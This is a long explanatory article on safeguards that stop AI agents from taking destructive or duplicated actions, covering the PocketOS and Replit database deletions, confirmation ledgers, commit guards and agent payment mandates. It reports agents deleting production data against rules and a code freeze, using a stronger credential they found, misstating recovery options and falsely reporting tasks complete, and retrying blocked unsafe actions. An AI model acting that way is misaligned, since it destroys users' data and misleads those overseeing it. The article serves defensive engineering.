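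The agent's explanation is the weakest evidence of the three. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that a model can produce a confession from patterns in its training and the conversation, without understanding what it did. The agent wrote its explanation after Crane asked why it had deleted the database, so the explanation is not a record of its earlier reasoning. It also cites a rule against destructive commands in git, a program for tracking code changes, but that rule didn't strictly cover deleting storage at Railway. Cursor and Anthropic had made no public statement by the time the data was restored, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

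### A valid identifier for the wrong volume

The deletion looks like a wrong decision rather than corrupted output, because the agent chose a harmful fix and then carried it out over several consistent steps. An unlucky sampled token could have determined the first choice between deleting the volume and asking Crane, but nobody has published a log that would show whether it did. Even so, the agent then had to search for an API token, read it and write the request, and it could have stopped at any of these points.

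A slip in the identifier is a much less likely explanation. Railway's volume identifiers look like this one from its customer forum:

8b5062ae-8ae9-49f9-824c-1cf0a414ddeb

In this standard format, 122 of the 128 bits are random. If Railway had a million volumes, a random identifier would match one of them with probability

10⁶ / 2¹²² ≈ 2 × 10⁻³¹

One wrong digit in the identifier would therefore almost certainly have produced an error message. Such an identifier protects against accidental corruption far better than the 24-event pattern in a nuclear weapon, but it didn't protect PocketOS because the agent had copied a genuine one.

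### Narrower credentials

Crane complained that every Railway token had full power over everything, and Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones existed. Both were partly right, because Railway's *Public API* documentation lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace and for one environment, such as staging or production, but none that permit only certain operations.

The safest token would have been one that could only change domains. Railway's server would then have refused the deletion, regardless of the agent's reasoning about the volume. A token limited to staging would probably also have stopped the deletion, but Crane needed his token to manage domains, presumably those of the live service. A token limited to the production environment could have managed those domains, but it might still have been able to delete the production volume.

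Nobody had given the agent this token for its task. Restricting an agent's official tools gives little protection if the agent can also run shell commands, read a stronger credential from a file and contact the server directly. A company has to limit or remove every credential the agent can reach.

Railway now tells agents to choose the narrowest token that works and never to write one into source code. This is only advice, and the PocketOS agent already had safety rules. Railway's server for the Model Context Protocol protects better. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects to share, and the agent gets a short-lived token that isn't stored on disk. An agent that finds an old token elsewhere can still bypass the server's fixed set of tools, although Abdelwahab writes that these tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

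### Confirmations the agent can and cannot complete

Crane wanted destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent couldn't complete by itself. His first example, typing the volume's name, probably wouldn't meet that requirement. The agent's token gave it access to the whole account, so it could have looked up the name and copied it into a second request.

The name might not have warned a person either. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer reported on Railway's forum that they had deleted a production volume with the same API call (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). The customer had found two volumes attached to one database and removed the wrong one. Its name, `postgres-volume-vnwG`, gave no hint that it held live data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and the thread mentions no recovery. The employee also said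 that the API bypassed the dashboard's 48-hour safeguard, so Railway's support staff knew about this gap before the PocketOS deletion.

A more useful extra field would name the environment the agent expected to affect. If the agent's explanation was accurate, it would have written "staging", and Railway could have compared this with its own records. The explanation also suggests that one identifier may have covered both environments, so the check would have to refuse any deletion that also reached production. Even then, an agent could change the field to "production" after the error message and try again.

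Requiring approval through a separate channel would have had a better chance of preventing the deletion. Railway could have emailed an administrator for approval before deleting PocketOS's production database. Since nobody had asked for the deletion, the request would have been surprising and easy to refuse. This would work only if Railway wrote the message from its own records and the agent couldn't access the administrator's email. People often approve frequent permission prompts out of habit, but these requests would be rare because companies rarely delete their production databases.

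However, many companies create and delete test databases automatically, and waiting for a person would delay that work. Railway could exempt test environments, but then the protection would depend on labelling them correctly.

### Delayed deletion and separate backups

Within days, Railway extended the dashboard's 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) gives the PocketOS case as the reason. Railway also began delaying deletion of the backups.

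This delay is the safeguard most likely to have worked, because it doesn't require anyone to recognize a bad request in advance. It protects equally against a wrong decision, a corrupted identifier or injected text if someone notices in time, and Crane noticed within minutes. The service would still have gone down, because a volume is frozen during the 48-hour delay. Administrators receive an email with a link that restores the volume, according to a reply in the forum thread *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*. PocketOS would probably have been offline for minutes or hours, instead of losing three months of bookings over a weekend.

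The delay makes a deletion reversible only until the delay ends. The agent deleted the database on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday afternoon, too early for a company that didn't look at its systems until Monday. As with firing circuits, every route to the action also needs the safeguard, and Railway's API lacked it at the time of the deletion.

Separate backups would also have limited the loss. PocketOS's three-month-old copy got the company running again but contained none of the recent bookings. A nightly copy would have reduced the loss to at most a day of data. It would have had to be stored outside the Railway account, because a token that can delete the database may also be able to delete any backup in the same account.

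The data was eventually recovered from a copy that Railway still had, but Crane didn't know the copy existed and couldn't restore it without Railway's help.

### Replit's shared database

A similar deletion happened in July 2025 on Replit, a platform where people build software by describing it to an agent. Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, had been building an app there for nine days when the agent deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

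Lemkin had declared a code freeze, so nothing was supposed to change. According to SaaStr, he had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. The warnings were only text in the model's context, and the platform had no way to enforce a freeze. Development and production also shared one database, so there was no staging copy that the agent could damage without affecting production.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back. He tried anyway and recovered the data (Fortune, 2025). Whoever handles such an incident should check the recovery options directly, because the agent that caused the damage may also be wrong about them.

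Replit responded by separating the development and production databases. Its documentation now states that the agent cannot modify the production database and can read only a copy of it. If a user removes a production database, Replit keeps it for seven days. An agent's mistake can still affect live data, because if the agent removes a column from the development database, publishing the app can remove it from production too. Replit flags changes that could lose data, lets the user test them on a copy and waits for approval, but these steps protect the data only if the user understands what the change will do.

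### One mistyped input at Amazon

The 2017 outage of Amazon's S3 storage service is closer to the case of a single wrong token, although a person made the error. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017) explains that an authorized employee was investigating a slow billing system on 28 February. At 9:37 a.m., following an established procedure, the employee ran a command meant to remove a few servers, but one input was wrong and the command removed many more.

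Some of those servers supported the index of everything stored in the region, and others supported the system that allocates space for new data. Both systems needed a full restart, which Amazon hadn't done in its larger regions for years. S3 did not work normally again until 1:54 p.m. For the first two hours, staff couldn't update the page that tells customers about outages, because its control panel also depended on S3.

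The decision to remove a few servers was reasonable, unlike the decision to delete PocketOS's volume. Retyping the input might have caught the slip, but Amazon instead changed the tool that carried out the command. The tool now removes servers more slowly and blocks any removal that would take a system below its minimum required capacity. This limit works whether the request comes from a typing error, a bad decision or a faulty program, because the tool checks the resulting capacity, not the reason for the request.

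Railway limits how many API requests a customer can send, but slowing requests down would not have saved PocketOS's data, since a single request deleted everything. A closer equivalent of Amazon's minimum would be a rule that blocks anyone from deleting a volume while a live service is using it. An agent could still disconnect the volume first, but that would stop the service, and somebody might notice while the data still existed. For payments, the equivalent is a daily limit that the bank enforces and the agent can't change.

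### Similar incidents later in 2026

Reports of agents deleting data continued after Railway's changes, though some are hard to verify. In September, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* described a developer's claim that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The developer had since removed the original post. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* covered the loss of a finished season of a Swedish competition show. The backup had failed, so the producers had to re-edit the season from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and not AI.

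*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells security products for AI systems, counts 188 known cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Calculating a rate would also require the number of agents in use.

In a later case, an agent erased a production database without running a delete command. In July, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, 2026) retold a developer's account of losing a website's data to Claude Opus 5. The agent ran `migrate diff`, a command in the database management tool Prisma that compares two versions of a database's structure. One of the command's arguments is the address of a "shadow" database, a temporary copy that Prisma empties before use. The agent supplied the production database's address, and Prisma reset all 22 tables. Backups and other sources saved part of the data.

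A confirmation rule that looked for words such as "delete" would have missed this command. A delay on deleting volumes would not have helped either, because the command removed only the volume's contents. Giving the agent a read-only login to the production database could have prevented the reset.

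## CapLease: one confirmation for one execution

Paying an invoice a second time does further harm, unlike deleting a database a second time. An agent can pay twice even when both payment calls are correct, because if it gets no reply to the first call, it can't tell whether the payment went through. CapLease, a system that Xu and colleagues describe in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, limits how many times software can act on one user confirmation. The tokens in that title are authorization credentials, not language-model tokens.

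Xu and colleagues give the example of a user who confirms one transfer of $500:

1. The system issues a credential that works once, and the transfer succeeds.
2. The acknowledgement gets lost on its way back to the agent.
3. The agent can't tell whether the money moved, so it asks to make the transfer again.
4. The system won't accept the used credential, but it issues a fresh one.
5. Another $500 leaves the account.

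Each credential worked only once, as intended, but a single confirmation led to two transfers. The one-time code in the earlier payment example has the same gap.

### From issued to committed

CapLease starts work after other software has decided that the agent may perform the action. For the £1,250 invoice from Harrow Paper, it would proceed as follows:

1. Software reduces the call to a canonical form, a single standard way of writing all calls that have the same effect. "1250.00" and "1,250" would become the same amount. The form covers the user, the operation, all its arguments and the account it affects.
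2. The user confirms the payment. The software binds this confirmation to the canonical form and to a number of uses, here one.
3. A database called the ledger stores a record marked "issued". It holds only one record for each combination of action and confirmation, so a repeated request gets the existing record back.
4. Just before paying, the software changes the record to "prepared" and calculates an idempotency key, an identifier by which the receiver can recognize a repeat of the same request. If two copies of the agent try this at once, only one succeeds.
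5. The software sends the payment to the bank with the key.
6. The bank returns a receipt containing the same key, and the software marks the record "committed".

The software has to mark the record "prepared" before it sends the payment because no single operation can update both the ledger and the bank. If it wrote the record only afterwards, a crash between the two steps would leave it with no record of the payment. When the software restarts after a crash, it finds the "prepared" record and resends the request with the same key. The bank then either makes the payment or returns the result of the earlier one. The record therefore has to survive crashes, unlike the short-lived selection in select-before-operate.

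The record includes the confirmation so that two genuine payments with the same canonical form, such as two months' rent, count separately. If the software shows the same confirmation request again, it must reuse the original identifier, or one decision could count as two. When an agent hands the job to another agent, it also hands over part of its allowance, so together they can't make more payments than the user confirmed.

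### Stored records and a cooperating receiver

CapLease gives the program that makes the payment a tamper-evident document containing the authorization details. To test whether this document matters, Xu and colleagues built a second system, Server Ledger, which keeps the details on a server and gives the program only a reference to them. Server Ledger stores the same records and prevented the same failures, so the protection comes from the records rather than the document's design.

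Systems without such records did much worse. PACT, which checks the source of each argument, and two other permission systems blocked 89% to 99% of unauthorized first actions in 282 test workflows. But they let through every repeat, because they decide whether an action is allowed without counting how often it has happened.

The ledger alone cannot prevent every double payment, because the software resends the request after a crash and only the receiver can stop that request from taking effect twice. When Xu and colleagues tried a receiver that ignored the key, crashes caused duplicates. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) also notes that saving the request on the agent's side can't replace a missing record at the receiver. If the receiver keeps no such record, it is safer for a large payment to stop after an unclear result and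 have someone check the account.

Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how the company handles these keys. In version 1 of its interface, Stripe saves the result of the first request and returns it for any later request with the same key. If the details have changed, it reports an error, so the key is also tied to the request's original contents. But Stripe may delete a key once it is 24 hours old, and then treats a request with that key as new. An agent that crashed on Friday, then resumed and resent the request on Monday, could pay twice even if its own ledger was correct. To prevent this, the recovery software would need to look up the payment at Stripe before resending such an old request.

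### Agents, crashes and reworded calls

To see how often agents repeat themselves, Xu and colleagues gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions, such as payments and credential changes. They combined each action with four kinds of unclear outcome and ran every combination three times, for a total of 10,152 runs. The agents asked for an equivalent action again in 39.8% of them:

| What happened after the first request | Runs with a repeated request |
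|---|---|
| The acknowledgement was lost | 58% |
| The request timed out | 46% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31% |
| The agent delegated the task or restarted | 24% |

A system that tracked only which credentials had been used issued a new one for each of 4,036 repeated requests. CapLease issued none for these requests and still allowed every legitimate first action. Xu and colleagues also ran 12,000 crash schedules, killing and restarting CapLease's processes at twelve points. No action happened twice, as long as the receiver honoured the key.

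Recognizing a repeat is harder when the agent words it differently. Among 324 pairs of calls with the same effect, canonical forms written for each tool reduced the number of missed pairs from 45 to 3. If the software misses a pair, it may ask the user to confirm what looks like a new payment. Treating different actions as the same is more dangerous, because a confirmation could then cover an action the user never saw. This error didn't occur in 324 pairs of calls with different effects, but a test of that size can't rule out a rate just under 1%.

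The protocol takes 0.92 milliseconds on average, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to write the call. Most of the effort is probably in writing and maintaining a canonical form for every dangerous tool.

A refusal also leaves the agent with an unfinished task. In 100 tasks under attack, agents safely completed 9 without structured feedback about the refusal, 37 with it, and 55 when they used the stated reason to make a new plan.

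### What CapLease has to trust

CapLease relies on other software to describe the tools correctly, to record where information came from and to apply the company's policy. Xu and colleagues ran 9,584 security cases with correct information and then introduced one error at a time:

| Error in the trusted information | Cases with an unsafe action |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A tool that changes something is marked read-only | 97.1% |
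| Outside text counts as the user's instruction | 94.1% |
| The company's policy is missing | 1.5% |

A mislabelled tool is a realistic danger because developers write the read-only labels for their own tools in the Model Context Protocol. Cryptographic signatures would show that nobody had altered a label, but not that the label was correct.

The guarantee also assumes that nobody restores the ledger from an old backup. If a user confirmed a payment on Monday and the agent made it on Tuesday, Monday night's backup would still list the confirmation as unused.

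### Verify-before-retry

A simpler defence is to check whether the payment went through before sending it again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) puts this check in a wrapper around the agent's tools. After an unclear reply, the wrapper waits briefly and reads the state of the outside system. If the action took effect, the wrapper reports success. If it didn't, the wrapper resends the request with the same idempotency key. If the result is uncertain, the wrapper waits and checks again.

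The CapLease experiments compared the wrapper with an agent that simply retried, in 300 runs on two simulated office tasks with a small Gemini model. When faults were frequent, the simple agent repeated an action in 72% of runs on one task and 76% on the other. The wrapper reduced both figures to 20%. In a separate test, a version that checked but never retried did about as well as the full wrapper, which suggests that most of the benefit came from checking.

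The check can fail when a request is slow instead of lost. Suppose a payment request times out at noon but stays in a queue until 12:10, when it goes through. Until then, the account looks the same as if the request had been lost. An agent that would resend a lost request at 12:05 will therefore resend this one too and pay the supplier twice. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) uses this argument to prove that checking alone can't guarantee a single execution unless the agent knows the longest possible delay.

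Li also measured the problem in 25,930 runs with nine models and six simulated services. For six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the results depended heavily on the fault:

| Fault | Runs with a duplicate action |
|---|---|
| The action happened, but the acknowledgement was lost | 0.5% |
| The request was still on its way when the agent checked | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

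The models handled lost acknowledgements well because they nearly always checked before retrying. The high repeat rates in the CapLease tests may therefore not apply to current models that can check the result. But in the main test, Li instructed the models to make sure every action happened exactly once, and the weaker models were much less careful without that instruction.

Checking even made some agents overconfident. Agents produced duplicates in about 30% of faulty runs for non-idempotent actions whose result they could look up, but in only 13% for actions whose result they could not. When the leading models could not check, they usually asked a human operator, who always knew the answer in this simulation. Automatic retries by the software below the model did the most damage, lowering the share of runs with exactly one execution from 72% to 50%, because they repeated the action before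 the model saw any error.

Waiting longer before checking helps if delays are short and predictable. When they ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited an hour executed the action exactly once in only 84% of runs. When every action accepted an idempotency key, the figure was 92%, and the average run took less than a minute.

Across all the faults Li tested with four models, offering keys reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred because a model left the key out of its first request or changed it for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". In the 432 cases where a model resent a delayed request with the original key, there were no duplicates. Having software create the key and attach it to every attempt, as CapLease does, is safer because a few wrong tokens can't change it.

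The agent's own report is little help in finding duplicate actions. Agents reported completing the task in 90% of the runs where they had repeated an action.

### Commit guards

An action that happens only once can still be wrong if something has changed since the agent planned it. For example, an agent might decide to publish a validated data snapshot just before a colleague withdraws the validation. A commit guard checks for such changes at the moment of the write.

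Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared three guards on the PostgreSQL database. They tested sixteen kinds of operation, making a change just before each write. Some changes made the operation unsafe, while others, such as an added audit note, were harmless.

| What the guard checks | Harmless changes that blocked the write | Unsafe writes in all trials |
|---|---|---|
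| Nothing | 0% | 45.5% |
| Whether anything in the system has changed | 100% | 0% |
| Whether the record the agent read has changed | 80% | 0% |
| Whether the listed safety conditions still hold | 0% | 0% |

The guard that checks conditions looks best, but it covers only the conditions somebody has listed. Zheng and colleagues added five unlisted hazards, and all five got past it. The guards that checked for any change, or for a change to the record, caught three.

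In one of the missed cases, another job began using a file just before the agent deleted it. Adding a search for other users of the file stopped every deletion when such a user was already recorded, but none when another process was recording the user at the same time. To prevent this, Zheng and colleagues made both processes wait for the same lock, which raised the typical deletion time from 2.1 to 2.3 milliseconds.

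The expected-balance field in the payment call has the opposite weakness, since any unrelated transaction can block a correct payment. A guard could instead require that the invoice is unpaid and the account holds at least £1,250. This would avoid most of these false alarms, but it would no longer catch a wrong amount that the account could cover.

One experiment shows how a single wrong token can defeat a guard. Each record had a version number, and the guard compared the current number with the one the model had written in its request. Suppose the model had seen version 17 but wrote 18 by mistake. If another process then made an unsafe change, the record would move to version 18 and the guard would let the write through. With three small open-weight models, 4.9% of decisions led to such unsafe writes. When the software used the number it had recorded itself, no decisions led to unsafe writes.

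Zheng and colleagues also studied what agents do after a guard blocks them. When agents were told only that the version had changed, and saw a possibly outdated copy of the record, they retried the unsafe action in 48.2% of cases. Telling them which condition had failed and its current value reduced this to 1.6%. Explaining a refusal therefore seems to help agents avoid unsafe retries as well as finish their tasks, although the guard still has to block the remaining attempts.

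### Cordon

CapLease and the commit guards examine one action at a time, but a series of acceptable actions can be harmful when combined. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a log containing a secret key, summarizes it and posts the summary to a company chat. Each step looks routine, but together they may reveal the key. Cordon treats the task as one transaction. It tracks which results influenced later ones and checks the task as a whole before releasing anything.

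Cordon stopped 45 risky workflows in its test. The imitations of existing defences missed 26 of them and detected five only after the harm was done. Chen and colleagues built the workflows by combining the limits of existing defences with five kinds of risk, so the results show that these defences have gaps, but not how often agents encounter them.

Cordon raised the average task time, including the wait for approval, from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when the approver accepted everything. When the approver rejected risky actions, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because many tasks ended early. Cordon typically undid local changes in about four milliseconds and left no stray files, while undoing them with Git left a median of 73 differences.

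Cordon can't take back an email or payment after releasing it. If a crash leaves it unclear whether a message went out, Cordon resends it only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed. Cordon also covers only actions that pass through it. Commands run in a sandbox with no network access by default, which should have stopped the PocketOS agent's request unless Railway had been on the list of permitted sites.

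### Errors made before the confirmation

Binding ties the payment to whatever the user confirmed, so it matters whether an error occurs before or after confirmation. Suppose the agent writes 280 instead of 183 in Harrow Paper's account number, an error that the IBAN's check digits don't catch.

| When the slip happens | Account the user confirms | Account in the payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
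| After the confirmation | 40718325 | 40728025 | The canonical forms differ, and the software refuses to pay |
| Before the confirmation | 40728025 | 40728025 | The forms match, and a stranger receives £1,250 |

If the slip comes before the confirmation, CapLease works as designed but allows one payment to the wrong account unless the user notices the two wrong digits. Whether the user notices depends on what the confirmation screen shows and how carefully they read it.

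*Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) measured a related effect with eight models and 200 simulated office workflows. The agents had to find a customer account, document or other record and then perform several actions on it. Without a safeguard, agents that had started with the right record later switched to a wrong one in 18% of workflows. Locking the agent to its first choice prevented this completely. But when the researchers planted a wrong first choice, the lock raised the number of wrong actions from 907 to 2,746.

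Having a small second model reread the original request before each action reduced the number of wrong actions to 189. When the agent's own model did the rereading, the number was 261, so most of the benefit came from rereading the request and a little from using a different model. The check also increased needless requests for clarification from 743 to 2,056 and reduced the share of workflows completed correctly from 29.2% to 25.2%.

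For the Harrow Paper invoice, software could compare the account number with the supplier register before asking the user to confirm. It would then catch the slip before any confirmation was bound to the wrong account number.

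## Several signatures: the Bybit theft and payment mandates for agents

CapLease asks only one user to confirm each payment, so a wrong account number can go through if that user overlooks it. Many companies guard against such mistakes by requiring several people to approve a large transfer. Multi-signature enforces this kind of rule with cryptography, letting an action take effect only when the holders of at least *m* out of *n* separate keys have signed it.

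Under a 2-of-3 rule, one mistaken or dishonest signer can't move the money, and neither can a thief who has stolen one key. The company can also lose one key without losing access, which matters for cryptocurrency because nobody can issue a replacement key.

### Two signatures out of three

Suppose, for illustration, that each signer approves one wrong payment in 100, independently of the others. Under a 2-of-3 rule, a wrong payment goes through only if at least two signers make this mistake:

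3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,400. Suppose also that each signer fails to respond in time to one correct payment in 20. A correct payment is then late if at least two signers fail to respond:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

or about 1 in 140.

Now suppose that all the signers read the payment on the same web page, and that a fault in the page makes one wrong payment in 100 look correct. The signers treat such a payment like any other correct one, so at least two of them sign it 99.3% of the time. The share of wrong payments that go through becomes

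0.01 × 0.993 + 0.99 × 0.0003 ≈ 0.0102

or about 1 in 98.

| Rule | Wrong payments approved, independent signers | Wrong payments approved, shared display | Correct payments held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 52 | 1 in 20 |
| 1 of 3 | 1 in 34 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 98 | 1 in 140 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 117 | 1 in 7 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 860 |

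With three signers, raising the number of required approvals, *m*, from 1 to 3 makes delays more than a thousand times as common. Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 reduces both wrong approvals and delays if the signers err independently, but it barely reduces wrong approvals caused by a corrupted shared display. The 3-of-3 rule prevents slightly more of those, but only because it holds up one in seven payments that look correct.

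These figures are for accidental faults. An attacker who controls the display can make every wrong payment look correct, and a 2-of-3 rule would then let 99.3% of them through.

### How Bybit's signers approved the wrong transaction

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai, kept much of its ether in a cold wallet, whose keys stay offline. The wallet used multi-signature software from the company Safe. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from it. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korean hackers, and Fortune (2026) calls it the largest financial theft ever reported.

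The FBI's notice doesn't explain how the thieves obtained the signatures. That account comes mainly from the security company Sygnia, whose interim report Bybit published, and from later analyses:

1. The attackers appear to have compromised a Safe developer's computer, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025).
2. On 19 February, they planted malicious code in Safe's web page. Coinspeaker's *Safe{Wallet} Under Fire* gives the time as 15:29 UTC.
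3. The code did nothing for almost two days, until Bybit began a routine transfer at 14:13 UTC on 21 February.
4. The page showed the signers that transfer, but the request they signed handed control of the wallet to the attackers. NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* reports that the wallet required at least three signers.
5. The signers approved the request without checking its full details on their hardware device, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*.
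6. Two minutes after the theft, the malicious code disappeared from Safe's servers. Investigators found a copy in saved Chrome browser data, as Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, reports.

The attackers did not need to forge a signature or steal a signer's key. Sygnia had found no compromise of Bybit's own systems by the time of its interim report, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. Each signature was valid for exactly the transaction that the wallet carried out, so binding worked as intended. An address checksum would not have helped either, because the attackers' address was valid.

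Software could have recognized that the transaction was unusual. Safe's transactions include a field that is 0 for an ordinary call and 1 for a call that runs another program's code with power over the wallet. Bybit's signers approved a transaction with this field set to 1. If the wallet had accepted a 1 only for a short list of known programs, it would have rejected the transaction no matter how many people had signed it.

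A hardware device has its own screen, so it could have given the signers a separate view of the transaction. But many devices show a complicated transaction only as a long string of hexadecimal digits, which few people can interpret. Donald Norman's objection to blaming the Phobos 1 operator seems to apply here, because designers should expect that people will approve things they can't read.

Signatures are independent only if each signer reads the action through a separate path. If each signer in the earlier example used a different display, and each display independently hid one wrong payment in 100, a 2-of-3 rule would approve about one wrong payment in 900, compared with one in 98 when the signers share a display. Maintaining a second program to decode transactions would cost very little relative to a transfer of Bybit's size.

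The same problem arises if three managers approve an agent's payment after reading the agent's summary of it. At least one of them should compare the stored payment with the original invoice. Replacing the managers with three language models would not solve the problem, because different models often make the same mistakes.

### Dynamic linking

European payment law has a rule about what a payer must see before approving a payment. Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which has applied since September 2019, requires "dynamic linking" when a customer authenticates an online payment:

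- The payer must be aware of the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code must be specific to that amount and payee.
- The bank must check that the code matches what the payer agreed to.
- Any change to the amount or the payee must invalidate the code.

For the Harrow Paper invoice, a code for £1,250 would not work for a payment of £125,000 or a payment to somebody else. Like the binding in CapLease, this catches only errors that occur after the payer approves the details.

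Article 5 also requires the bank to protect the integrity of the information it displays to the payer. This requirement addresses the weakness in the Bybit case, where the signers gave valid signatures based on a false display.

The rule is looser for batches of payments, where the code covers the total and the specified payees. If a company approved £1,000 for one supplier and £9,000 for another, swapping the two amounts would leave the total and the payees unchanged, so a bank that checked only what Article 5 requires would accept the swap. A company whose agent pays invoices in batches should therefore include the amount of each payment in what it signs.

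### A purchase with the user present

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to give agents' purchases similar protection. In April 2026, it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. Google released version 0.2 at the same time.

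AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can prevent injected text from taking over a model, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. The protocol limits the agent with mandates, which are signed records of what the user has authorized. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods, and a Payment Mandate covers the money.

The documentation uses a $199 pair of sneakers as an example. If the user is present, the purchase works as follows:

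1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a record of the items and the price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls.
3. The trusted surface displays them. The user approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs the mandates with the user's key.
4. The company that holds the user's card details checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment credential for this purchase.
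5. The shop checks that the Checkout Mandate matches its current basket.
6. The payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this basket, and then takes the money.

Both mandates contain a hash of the shop's signed record, so a change to the price would invalidate them. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires deterministic code to do every check, even if a language model handles the rest of a company's communication. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which explains how to use the protocol in a wider shopping standard, requires a canonical form for the data, as CapLease does.

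### A purchase with the user absent

If a user wants an agent to buy concert tickets the moment they go on sale, the user signs "open" mandates in advance. These contain limits, such as a list of acceptable items, a list of shops and a maximum amount, instead of a final price. They also name the agent's own key. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase and presents both sets. The shop and the payment companies then check that the purchase is within the limits.

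| Who signs | What they sign | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | The items and the price | An agent that misstates the price | A poor choice of product |
| User, present | The final purchase and payment | Any later change to either | A mistake the user overlooks on the screen |
| User, absent | The limits | A forbidden shop, item or amount | A bad purchase within the limits |
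| Agent | The final purchase, under the user's limits | Use of the user's open mandate by someone without the agent's key | Any mistake by the agent itself |
| Shop and payment processor | Receipts | An agent that misreports the result | A wrong purchase that everyone accepted |

When the user is absent, the safeguard is the check that the purchase fits the mandate's limits, and the agent's signature adds no independent check. Narrower limits therefore give more protection. An injected instruction can do little harm under a mandate for one model of sneaker from one shop at up to $200, but much more under a mandate for "a gift under $1,000". AP2 also recommends the shortest practical expiry time, and the open mandates in its examples last an hour.

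If a company can't verify a limit, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the final purchase. That is safer than guessing, but the tickets may sell out in the meantime.

It is unclear how open mandates fit with dynamic linking. The regulation requires a code for a specific amount and payee, and does not mention AI agents. A closed mandate signed by the user seems to fit the rule well, but an open mandate with a $200 ceiling and a choice of shops fits less easily, because the user never sees the final payment.

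### Displays, units and repeated purchases

AP2's protection depends on the trusted surface showing the user what the mandate contains. In one of the documentation's examples, a request to approve a $150 rabbit, the agent supplies the text for the confirmation screen and the mandates to be signed as separate objects. The text includes "USD 150.00", and the mandates give the amount as 15000 in cents. If an app displayed the text without comparing it with the mandates, a compromised agent could show the user $150 and get a signature for $1,500. The Bybit attackers deceived the signers in essentially this way. The example is only an illustration, and elsewhere AP2 requires the surface to display the mandate's contents. An app can avoid the problem by generating the screen from the mandate itself.

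The trusted surface may also be part of the same application as the shopping agent, as long as it runs ordinary code. This prevents the language model from controlling what the screen shows, but it does not protect against malicious code in the application, such as the code the attackers planted in Safe's web page.

Units are another possible source of error. AP2 defines the limit on a single payment as a whole number of cents, and one example correctly uses 20000 for $200. But another example gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars, and the limit on total spending across several payments also appears to be in dollars. A developer who confused the two could set a limit a hundred times too high, and every later signature would still be valid. The trusted surface should therefore show the limit as a normal price, such as "$200.00".

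AP2 relies partly on the agent to prevent repeated purchases. It forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate for another purchase until it has received a signed rejection of the first. If the reply gets lost, the agent must wait instead of trying again. The payment companies may reject overlapping purchases, but the specification doesn't require them to. AP2 suggests keeping the agent's key in ordinary code that checks each mandate before signing, so that the model can't sign twice by mistake. A record kept by the receiver, as in CapLease, would be stronger because it would still work if the agent's software were compromised.

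### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Drecksler (2026) reports in *Google and Mastercard contribute agentic commerce standards to FIDO Alliance* that Mastercard announced its own framework, Verifiable Intent, in March 2026. The FIDO Alliance is now using Google's and Mastercard's contributions as a starting point for common specifications. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that writes them.

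Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as a standard for defining and communicating the user's consent, and Verifiable Intent as a standard for recording that consent so that others can verify it. A bank handling a dispute could use this record to check whether the agent exceeded its authority.

This helps decide who should bear a loss, but the record is just as valid if the user approved the wrong thing. If someone signs a limit of $20,000 but meant $200, both schemes treat $20,000 as the user's intent.

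EMVCo, which manages the standards for chip cards, has also released a draft framework for card payments made by agents. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let the companies involved in a card payment see what the consumer had authorized, information they don't routinely share today.

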